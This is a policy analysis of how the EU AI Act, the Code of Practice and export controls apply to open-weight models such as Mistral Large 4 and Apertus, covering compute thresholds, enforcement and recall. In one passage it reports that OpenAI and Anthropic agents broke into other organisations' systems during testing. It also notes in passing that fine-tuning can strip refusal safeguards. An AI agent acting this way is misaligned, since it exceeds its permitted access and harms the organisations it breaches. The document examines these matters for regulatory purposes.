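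Under its guidelines, the Commission treats a demand for personal data as a kind of payment, unless the provider uses the data only for the model's security. This could affect developers who try to release a model cautiously. Apertus 1.5, for example, has a gate on Hugging Face that lets the team contact people who download it. Messages about safety fixes should be acceptable, but the team could lose its exemption if it sent a newsletter with a commercial purpose.

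A provider can verify users' identities and forbid uses that would seriously endanger the public, as long as the rules are proportionate and do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. A European developer that blocked American and Chinese users from downloading its model to respect a US–China release limit might therefore lose the exemption. It could argue that its safety reason made the discrimination fair, but the guidelines do not settle this.

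### When a model poses systemic risk

The Act reserves its heaviest duties for models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as the best models improve. Because this standard is hard to apply directly, the Act also sets a threshold for training compute. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total.

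According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will cross that line, even if it has not done so yet. Developers reserve chips before a large training run, so many will know before training starts. The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the method. The estimate may be off by up to 30 percent.

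The provider can argue at the same time that its model is an exception, but it must supply evidence, such as benchmark results showing that the model is well behind the leaders. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk rather than proof that there is none. This is sensible for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. The systemic-risk duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, and they end only if it agrees.

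Mistral would find this argument awkward to make for Large 4. The model is behind the best closed models in general ability, but Mistral advertises it as one of the top five on an independent index of cybersecurity skill, and as better than closed frontier models at locating objects in images. The Commission could cite these claims in response.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what it should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. A model is presumed to have a large reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. That test suits hosted services better than downloads, because a company that runs a copy of Apertus on its own computers may never have registered with anyone. A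 provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

Once a model is in the systemic-risk category, its licence makes no difference. Recital 104, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 104* reproduces, explains that transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to excuse a provider from its obligations. Four further duties then apply under Article 55. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines summarises them:

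- evaluate the model with standardised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and attack

A developer of a hosted model can carry out all four duties for as long as customers use it. A developer that has published its weights can keep testing its own copy, but it will often learn of incidents from the news and no longer has any reason to protect the weights from theft. Most of the useful work on an open model therefore has to happen before release, although the Act's duties last for the model's lifetime.

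### How much training crosses the line

For a language model, the calculation is the one used earlier for limit B:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

The European Commission's formula for dense models, which use all their weights for every token, is based on total parameters. Its general method counts the operations performed in training, so the calculation for a mixture-of-experts model should use active parameters.

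The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, all active, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24.

This is 63 percent of the threshold. The team's own figure is slightly higher, at 6.7 × 10^24, because the simple formula leaves out some of the computation. Dividing 10^25 by six times the number of active parameters gives the number of training tokens at which a model reaches the threshold.

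| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | 22 billion | 76 trillion |
| Large 3 | 41 billion | 41 trillion |
| Large 4 | 49 billion | 34 trillion |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 24 trillion |
| Large 2 | 123 billion | 14 trillion |

The table shows how much the mixture-of-experts design helps a developer stay below the threshold. Large 4 is far bigger than Large 2, but a developer can train it on more than twice as many tokens before reaching the threshold.

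Mistral has not published Large 4's token count. Thirty-four trillion is a lot, but not an unusual amount in this industry, and the Commission's own worked examples include two small models trained on 36 trillion tokens each. The guidelines also offer a way to estimate compute from hardware, which is more useful here:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × share of that speed achieved.

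Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 chips for about two months, or 5.2 million seconds. Nvidia rates chips of this generation at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At full speed the cluster would have performed about 5 × 10^25 operations, so Large 4 exceeded the 10^25 threshold if Mistral achieved more than about 20 percent of peak speed. The Apertus team achieved about 31 percent on older chips. At that rate, training Large 4 would have taken about 1.5 × 10^25 operations.

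Large 4 is probably above the threshold, but its total could be just below it. Mixture-of-experts models often use chips less efficiently, because data has to travel between chips that hold different experts. The whole cluster may not have been busy for the full two months. And 1.5 × 10^25 operations would mean training on about 52 trillion tokens, which is high.

### Later training counts too

The threshold applies to all the training a model receives from its provider. The European Commission treats all development from the start of the main training run, including any after release, as part of the same model. For example, the large Apertus 1.5 model's additional 2 trillion training tokens add about 0.8 × 10^24 operations to the team's own figure for the first version, bringing the total to roughly 7.5 × 10^24. The team could train the same model on about 6 trillion more tokens before it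 had to notify anyone.

Stanciuc reported that Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks between its preview and the release of its weights. If Mistral had used the whole cluster at 31 percent efficiency, this would have added 5 × 10^24 operations. The true amount was smaller, because the same infrastructure was serving the preview to users. But a provider that started just under the threshold could cross it through such further training, and would have to notify the Commission once it foresaw this.

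Developers also have to count the computing they use to generate private training data, including data they throw away. If a model writes 100 practice answers and the developer keeps the best ten, the computing used for all 100 counts. Developers don't have to count computing used for failed experiments, safety tests, or synthetic data that is already public.

The most important omission concerns distillation, or training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The developer does not have to count the computing used to train the large model, so the small one can remain far below the 10^25 threshold. The Commission can designate such a model, but it first has to find out that the model exists.

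### Has Mistral notified any model?

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that Mistral had notified the Commission of any model. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but no such list appeared to be available.

This is weak evidence that Mistral has not notified, because providers do not have to announce a notification and much of their contact with the regulator is private. The European Commission says it prefers to check compliance through "technical compliance dialogues" with providers before turning to the fines and orders it has been able to use since August 2026. Mistral may well have discussed Large 4 with the AI Office in such a dialogue before publishing the weights.

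Mistral has until August 2027 to bring its older models into compliance, as do other providers with models put on the market before August 2, 2025. Those older models include Large 2, which would have crossed the threshold with only 14 trillion tokens. Large 4 has no such grace period, so if its compute is above 10^25 and Mistral told nobody, the company has broken the law.

### The Code of Practice

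The Act states its duties only briefly, so the Commission asked independent experts to write a more detailed, voluntary Code of Practice. The Code came out in July 2025 and has three chapters. Any provider can use the chapters on transparency and copyright, but the chapter on safety and security is relevant only to models with systemic risk. An open-source developer whose models are not in that category can ignore most of the Code outside the copyright chapter.

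The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a provider should manage the most serious risks, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and with cyberattacks. A signatory decides in advance how much risk it will accept, although the AI Office can challenge that level. The signatory then tests the model against the level and sends the AI Office a report by the time the model reaches the market. If the risk is too high, the signatory has to reduce it or hold the model back.

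The chapter makes one allowance for open weights: developers must guard them against theft only until they publish them. It is stricter about safeguards, which must withstand deliberate attack, including hostile fine-tuning, and developers must take their release plans into account. Refusal training alone could not satisfy this, because fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can undo it. A developer would have to show that the model is safe enough without its refusals, perhaps because dangerous material was never in the training data.

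The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. They include Mistral and several other European developers that publish weights, including Black Forest Labs, Aleph Alpha, Pleias and the French company LINAGORA. The large American signatories are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The list does not include Meta, Kyutai, the Swiss universities or any Chinese developer.

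The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code allows providers without a systemic-risk model to sign the safety chapter, so a signature does not prove that a company has such a model. Pleias, which trains only small models, clearly has no model near the threshold. Companies sign partly because it makes the regulator easier to deal with. The Commission mainly checks whether signatories keep to the Code, and it may take their compliance into account when it sets a fine. A company that has not signed must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties, and can expect more requests for information.

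### Changing someone else's model

Many European companies build on models that others have published, and the Act does not make clear when these companies become providers. Under another European Commission rule of thumb, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

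A modifier that becomes a provider must document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the new version presumably has it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the four further duties.

Very few modifiers will use a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the modifier would need more than 3.3 × 10^24, about half of what it took to train the larger Apertus model from scratch. The earlier fine-tuning example took 3 × 10^20 operations, about one ten-thousandth of that threshold. H Company can therefore improve a Chinese model, or a hobbyist can remove the refusals from Large 4, without becoming a provider.

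The compute threshold spares thousands of small developers paperwork, but it is a poor measure of danger. In principle, the Commission asks whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and removing all the safeguards from a strong hacking model might do so. In its guidelines, however, the Commission offers only the compute figure as a test and describes the rule as mainly meant for the future. It could treat a small but dangerous modification as an exception, but the person who made it would have some reason to complain that they had no fair warning.

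A company can also become a provider without modifying the model. Suppose a Chinese developer clearly bars the use of its model in the EU, and a German company builds a product on it anyway. The German company takes over the provider's duties when it puts the product on the EU market.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744). The regulation was published on July 24 and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Its main effects are outside the rules for open models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and new bans on certain uses of AI.

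The Omnibus did not change the duties for models. The Commission's online text of the Act marks every passage that the Omnibus amended, and Articles 51, 52 and 53 are unmarked. Constantin (2026) also reported, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, that the summer's revision did not change the systemic-risk rules.

The AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising AI products built by the same company that made the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Mistral's chatbot is one example. The office, which also oversees Large 4's weights, can therefore see how people use the model, at least on Mistral's servers.

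A change to the threshold would matter much more than the Omnibus. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes the 10^25 threshold as "currently under review". The Commission can change it without a new act of parliament, and Article 51 requires it to do so when the figure no longer reflects the state of the art. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) noted that the Commission's research centre had already studied alternatives, including benchmarks and a model's reach. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, Large 4 would almost certainly fall outside the presumption, and probably no European open-weight model would reach the new threshold for some time.

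A higher threshold would make designation more important, but progress on it has been slow. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document that listed new rules on the criteria for designation among the work the Commission would put off.

### Do the duties deter open releases?

The case that they do rests more on uncertainty than on cost. A company that reaches 10^25 operations has spent tens of millions of dollars on computing, so it can afford some testing and a few lawyers. But it can't easily be confident that it has complied. The Act requires it to reduce risks throughout the model's life, yet it has no control over the copies after publication. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to keep the model on its own servers, where it can correct mistakes. The classification rules add to the uncertainty. After companies raised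 questions in webinars and consultations, the AI Office had to issue further answers on how it interprets the rules, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

Smaller developers might also stop training just short of the threshold. A university, for example, could decide that training on another few trillion tokens was not worth the added legal duties, and publish a weaker model than it could have made.

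European developers' conduct gives this argument little support. Mistral, which had already signed the Code, published Large 4 in October 2026, almost three months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. It chose a licence that probably forfeits the open-source exemption, so it apparently valued income from hosting companies more than relief from paperwork. The Apertus team shortened its latest training run to save computing time, and it publishes far more than the Act requires. Some deterrence could go unnoticed, because a firm that gave up on a release for legal reasons might not announce it, but the Act has not deterred the strongest European developer.

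### Are they strong enough for weights nobody can recall?

The opposite complaint is that the Act relies on procedures suited to products a company can repair. Suppose the company in Lyon distils a model from the outputs of a larger one, using 8 × 10^24 operations. The model is ordinary at most tasks but very good at breaking into computers, and the company publishes it under Apache 2.0. Because the model is below the threshold, the company does not have to notify anyone. It has to give the public a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, but neither would reveal that the model is dangerous.

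The Commission could designate the model once it learned what the model could do. But the company's duties would begin only when the Commission told it of the decision, and people could have made thousands of copies by then. Anyone who made the model more dangerous by fine-tuning it would probably have no duties.

Defenders of the Act can point out that it works better for large models. A provider that plans to use more than 10^25 floating-point operations must tell the Commission before it trains the model, which leaves months for tests and private discussion. A provider that has signed the Code has also promised not to release a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. These measures offer real protection, and neither the United States nor China has promised the other anything comparable for open weights.

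The Act's notification rule works best for models trained with the most compute, which were already the easiest to notice. As training methods improve, more models with dangerous capabilities will fall below the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, and raising it would let even more of them go unreported. The Commission could reduce this problem by requiring notification when a model reaches a set score on a hacking or biology test, which the Act already allows. Until it does, developers of models below the threshold have no legal duty to measure those skills before publishing.

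## Could European law stop a release?

The European Commission can order a provider to take a model off the EU market, but nobody needs its permission to publish weights, so an order may come too late to stop a release. Export law could apply earlier, because a government can require a licence before technology leaves the country, but European governments would first have to put model weights on a control list.

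### What the Commission can order

The mildest of the powers that took effect on August 2, 2026 is a request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must state its purpose, set a deadline, and warn the provider that it can be fined for a misleading answer.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, it can demand access to the weights, the servers that host the model and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging, so that the provider cannot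 watch the tests. The AI Office doesn't need most of these powers for an open-weight model, because it can download the weights.

The Commission can then request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. The article sets no specific condition for a recall beyond the general requirement that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could therefore argue that it may withdraw a dangerous model even if the provider has broken no rule, though a court would probably want strong evidence.

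A provider that refuses such a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. Three percent of Mistral's annualised revenue in February 2026 was about $12 million, so on that figure its maximum fine would be €15 million. That is less than 1 percent of what Mistral raised in September 2025, but it could ruin a start-up. The provider gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine.

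The procedural rules also give the Commission the closest thing in EU law to a power to block a release. Since August 10, it has been able to order urgent interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act (a prima facie infringement).

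A company would not break the Act just because its model scored above a limit agreed by the US and China. But it would break the Act if it trained a model with more than 10^25 operations without notifying the Commission, or if it ignored an obvious systemic risk. For a smaller model, the Commission might have to rely on something like a missing summary of the training data, even if its real concern was that the model could be used for hacking. A provider could also argue that the Commission gave itself a power that the Act does not contain, because Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures.

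### What it has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes a change of tone after a year of cooperative supervision. His firm represents model providers in the EU, so he saw both periods firsthand. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She did not name the companies, but Mistral was probably one of them.

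The Commission has gone further with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the office asked for more information in November, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

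On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents. By early December, the Commission had announced no recall, formal evaluation or fine under these powers. Several civil society groups have urged EU leaders to back the full sequence of measures, up to removal from the market, and want the AI Office to verify what providers declare, for example about training compute.

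Checking takes people. The two units that enforce the Act employed 71 between them in the summer, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Only one of the units deals with the risks of the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives its size in July, while Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes Virkkunen's figure of more than 40. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

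A scientific panel of 60 outside experts assists the AI Office and can send it a formal alert about a model. The AI Office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). For open models, this channel may matter more than the number of staff, because if a company below the compute threshold is about to publish a dangerous model, an employee may be the only person who can warn the Commission in time.

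### An open model goes through the process

Suppose the company in Lyon trains a new model with 2 × 10^25 operations. It notifies the Commission before training starts, as the Act requires. The AI Office may ask questions, but the Act sets no waiting period and the company does not need a reply to its notification. The company then tests the model, writes up the risks and posts the weights on Hugging Face under Apache 2.0.

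On Thursday a researcher shows that the model, with its refusals removed, can break into hospital networks. The AI Office downloads the model, consults the Board by email and confirms the finding within a week. The Commission orders a recall, and the company deletes the model's Hugging Face page the same afternoon. By then people would have downloaded the model roughly a million times, assuming the same rate as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, about 100,000 downloads a day.

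The recall fails in this example even though the Commission acted quickly and the company obeyed. The company cannot delete the copies other people hold, and the licence lets them post those copies again. Articles 91 to 93 apply only to the provider, not to Hugging Face or to someone who reposts an unchanged model. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lets national authorities order websites to remove illegal content, but whether that covers the weights of a recalled model is untested.

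After the order, European cloud companies would probably stop offering the model. Banks and hospitals would probably stop using it too, but they are the users least likely to attack anyone with it.

The Commission's best chance to act was in the months between the notification and the Tuesday release. It could have demanded test results and, if the company was doing too little about the hacking risk, ordered an interim measure. This would have required staff who could judge an unfinished model and a legal basis for acting before release.

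### Where the Act applies

That legal basis is in dispute. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page, the Act does not cover research, development and prototyping before a model reaches the market. Lawyers have made this point about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, which happened during testing. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, also found legal experts doubtful about how far the Commission's powers extend. If they are right, a provider could tell the AI Office that an unreleased model is outside its authority. The Commission has a good reply: lawmakers wanted providers to report a model before training it, so they must have meant some of the Act to apply before release. But the Commission would be making this argument in court for the first time, possibly at short notice.

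Research loses its exemption when it becomes a product, and it is not always clear when that happens. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that academics who post models on GitHub or Hugging Face alongside their papers may fall under the Act without realising it. Apertus is even harder to describe as pure research, because its team invites everyone to use it.

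The European Commission confirms in its answers to common questions that the law also covers foreign providers. Under its guidelines, uploading a model to a public download site counts as placing it on the market, so the Commission has the same powers over a Chinese model on Hugging Face as over a French one, though it would find it harder to collect a fine from a provider in China.

The AI Act's focus on the EU market also leaves a gap, because a US–China limit on releases would have to protect people everywhere. If the Commission ordered the company in Lyon to withdraw its model, the company could block visitors from the EU and keep offering the file to everyone else.

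The Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively" for military or national security purposes (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). A version of Large 4 built only for the French army would be exempt, but the public download is not, even though soldiers can use it. Member states remain responsible for national security, so France could use its own powers to stop a release that the Commission had no grounds to stop, or to resist a Commission order that affected French defence.

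### Export controls

The EU's dual-use regulation (2021/821) covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Exporters need a licence to send any item on its common list out of the EU. A member state can also add items to a national list for reasons of public security or human rights, as the Netherlands has done with chipmaking machines. Other member states can require a licence for items on that list case by case, but exporters there are otherwise free to sell them.

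The Commission did not add AI model weights to the common list when it updated the list in 2025. It can make such updates on its own, but only to follow commitments that member states have accepted in international export control groups or treaties. The main group for this kind of technology is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which decides by consensus and has 42 members, including the United States and Russia but not China. A deal between Washington and Beijing would therefore give the Commission no basis for adding weights to the list unless European governments accepted the commitment too.

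The United States briefly had such a control under a rule on closed models that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it. After the June 2026 order to Anthropic, which also rested on export law, the European Commission was left to assess the effect on users in Europe (China Daily, 2026).

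One existing entry on the EU list might apply to a few models. It covers software specially designed to generate or deliver "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to take data or run an attacker's commands. A general model like Large 4 is not specially designed for this, but the penetration-testing variant that Mistral plans for vetted partners might be. If so, Mistral could need a licence to send it abroad.

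### Is publishing weights an export?

Even if weights were on the list, the regulation exempts software and technology "in the public domain", which here means anything available without restrictions on its further dissemination. Copyright alone does not count as a restriction. Apertus clearly qualifies under its Apache 2.0 licence. Large 4 probably does too, because its licence limits who may sell access to the model but lets anyone pass on the file. So a person in Munich does not need an export licence to email either model to a friend in Boston.

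The law is less clear about the first upload. The weights are private until the company in Lyon uploads them, and the regulation counts making software available online to people outside the EU as an export. A government could argue that the company needs a licence for that upload, even though it would put the weights in the public domain.

The Dutch government once made this argument about a scientific paper. In 2012 it required Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, to get an export licence before he sent the American journal *Science* a paper on how he had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. He got the licence, and *Science* published the paper. The regulation exempts basic research and information already in the public domain, but in 2013 a court held that the paper was neither and upheld the requirement. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural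 grounds, without deciding whether the paper had needed a licence.

The case is a useful precedent because a European government used export law before publication, which is when a control on weights would have to work. But it is only one case, and the authorities already knew about the experiment. An export office could not ask the company in Lyon to apply for a licence if it had never heard of the company. Once the weights were online, the exemption would protect everyone who copied them, though the government could still prosecute the company.

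### Routes for the three limits

The EU could apply parts of the three hypothetical limits under existing law, but it would need new law to impose a general ban on publishing certain weights. The times in the table are estimates.

| Limit | Route | Who decides | Likely time | New law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (capability) | Interim measure or withdrawal, one model at a time | Commission, without a vote | Days to months | No |
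| B (compute) | National export list | One government | A few months | Yes, a national measure |
| C (delay) | Binding commitment by one provider | Commission, if the provider offers it | Weeks to months | No |
| C (delay) | Revised Code of Practice | Experts and the AI Office, then each signatory | About a year | No |
| A, B or C, for every developer | Amendment to the AI Act | Parliament by majority, Council by qualified majority | Eight months to three years | Yes |

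Limit A fits the AI Act best, because the Act already covers what a model can do. The Commission could designate a model as posing systemic risk, evaluate it and restrict it. But it would have to justify each decision by the danger of that particular model, and could not rely only on a score that two other governments had chosen.

Limit B resembles the compute threshold already in the Act, but crossing that threshold only brings extra duties. The Commission can change the threshold unless Parliament or the Council objects, but it cannot turn the duties into a ban. Export law suits limit B better than the Act does, because control lists consist largely of technical thresholds. A French decree could require a licence to export unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would not bind a developer in Germany, and the French government would have to act against Mistral,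 France's leading AI company.

Limit C could start without a new law. During talks with the AI Office under Article 93, a provider with a systemic-risk model can offer to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make the promise binding. Mistral could promise to keep its next large model on its own servers for six months, and would then face a fine if it published early. It would have little reason to volunteer unless the Commission was threatening something worse. A new edition of the Code of Practice could include the same commitment for every signatory with such a model. Experts took about ten months to write the first edition, and companies could decline to sign the next one.

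Any limit that applied to every developer would need an amendment to the AI Act or a separate law. Either would need a qualified majority in the Council, where the member states vote, which means at least 15 of the 27 countries with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. France could not block such a law alone, and even with Germany it would need two more countries.

The Digital Omnibus gives an idea of how long a ban on publishing weights might take to pass. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the Council of the EU (2026) records Parliament's vote on June 16 and its own on June 29. The law took effect in late July, after about eight months. That was quick, because everyone wanted to postpone duties due to start in August. A ban would divide governments and companies much more, and the original AI Act took over three years. A disaster could speed things up. In 2021, the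 EU passed its COVID certificate law about three months after the Commission proposed it.

A developer could also challenge a ban in court. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression, scientific research and the freedom to conduct a business, and any restriction on these freedoms must be proportionate. Limit C would be the easiest to defend, since it only postpones publication. A fixed compute limit would be the hardest to defend, because it would also stop harmless models.

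## Would a limit restrict European models in practice?

A release limit would restrict European developers today only if it were set below what they can build, in which case they would lose their best product. Mistral's Large 4 is the only European model near any limit that Washington and Beijing are likely to set. At release, its general ability was roughly 11 months behind the best closed models and about three months behind the best Chinese open ones. It is much closer to the leading models in hacking.

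### How testers compare models

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The tests are mostly in English, so a model gets no credit for good Polish or Romansh, and none of them measures hacking. Artificial Analysis listed these scores for open-weight models in November 2026:

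| Model | Developer | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | China | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | United States | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | 30 |
| Large 4 | Mistral | France | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | China | 20 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection AI | United States | 18 |

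Inkling 2 Small is American, so Mistral doesn't have the strongest open model outside China on this index. Large 4 is still a big step for Europe. In April the ten highest-scoring open models were all Chinese, and the best two from elsewhere came from Google and Nvidia (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Large 4 is also uneven across subjects. Raschka (2026) splits its result into 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general knowledge, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science.

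Scores from different versions of the index aren't directly comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* page gave the preview of Large 4 a score of 38 on an earlier version, and the same model scored 25 on the new one. A treaty that banned models scoring above 30 would have covered it one month but not the next. The earlier version still allows a rough comparison with closed models, since Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 in September, probably on nearly the same version.

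The research group Epoch AI takes a different approach, because it wants to compare models released years apart. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a statistical model that places every AI model and every test on one scale. In simplified form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a describes how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model that does well on hard tests gets a high C even if it never took the easy ones. The resulting Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It warns that a specialised model can get a low score while being very capable in its own field.

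The UK government's AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, run their own tests and pay particular attention to hacking.

### From points to months

A lag in months is easier to understand than a gap in points. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates a model's lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high and counting the months between the two releases.

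Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend heavily on the tests. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. On the Artificial Analysis index at the time, yaroslavvb found that it matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in December 2025. On Epoch AI's scale, the first closed model to reach GLM-5.2's level was Gemini 3 Pro, seven months earlier. Part of the difference may come from developers tuning their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Epoch AI thinks such tuning may cause its figures to understate the gap. The longer estimates therefore deserve more weight.

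Epoch AI's data run to September 1, 2026, too early for Large 4, but an estimate is possible. On the earlier Artificial Analysis scale, Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 14, GLM-5.2 scored 34 and the Large 4 preview scored 38. Medium 3.5 and GLM-5.2 also have ECI scores, of 142.5 and 152.0, so 20 points on one scale correspond to 9.5 on the other. Extending that line gives

152.0 + 4 × (9.5 / 20) ≈ 154

for Large 4. A line through two points is crude, and the true score could easily be two or three points away.

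| Mistral model | Released | ECI | First closed model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large 2 | July 2024 | 127.5 | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 3.5 months |
| Medium 3 (API only) | May 2025 | 135.3 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 8 months |
| Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 142.5 | o1, December 2024 | 16 months |
| Large 4 | October 2026 | about 154 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | about 11 months |

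Mistral fell steadily further behind for almost two years and then partly caught up. Some of the decline reflects size, since the two Medium models were not built to be Mistral's best. Even the measured scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Medium 3.5 runs from 139.7 to 145.3, which corresponds to a lag of 13 to 17 months on its trend line. Matching GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.4, as yaroslavvb does, would cut Large 4's lag to about eight months.

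The best Chinese open models score between Mistral's Large 4 and the best closed models. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Large 4 scored higher than GLM-5.2, released in June, but its estimated ECI score of 154 is below the 157 of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July. Mistral was therefore about three months behind China in October, and by November Moonshot had the much stronger K3.1 Pro.

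These lags measure how long ago the frontier reached the same level, and catching up could take longer. The frontier has gained about 14 ECI points a year since late 2024. Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3* page gives 173 as the best score to date, and Globaia, whose dashboard uses Epoch AI's method, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November. Large 4 is about 19 points below those scores, or about 16 months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI refits the scale as new results arrive, so scores taken at different times can differ by a few points.

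### When a frozen limit starts to bind

Suppose the United States and China agree on January 1, 2027 that nobody may publish a model stronger than the best closed model of that day, and they never raise the line. Epoch AI's trend puts the frontier on that date at about 170. The time before a European model crosses the line is

months = 12 × (limit − best European score) / European gain per year.

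If Europe was at 154 at the end of October 2026 and gains 14 points a year, as the frontier does, it would need 12 × 16 / 14, or nearly 14 months, to gain the 16 points that separate it from the limit. The first European model above the limit would then appear in mid-December 2027, just over 11 months after the agreement. This delay matches Europe's lag behind the frontier, because a developer that improves at the same rate as the frontier reaches a frozen limit as many months after the freeze as it was behind.

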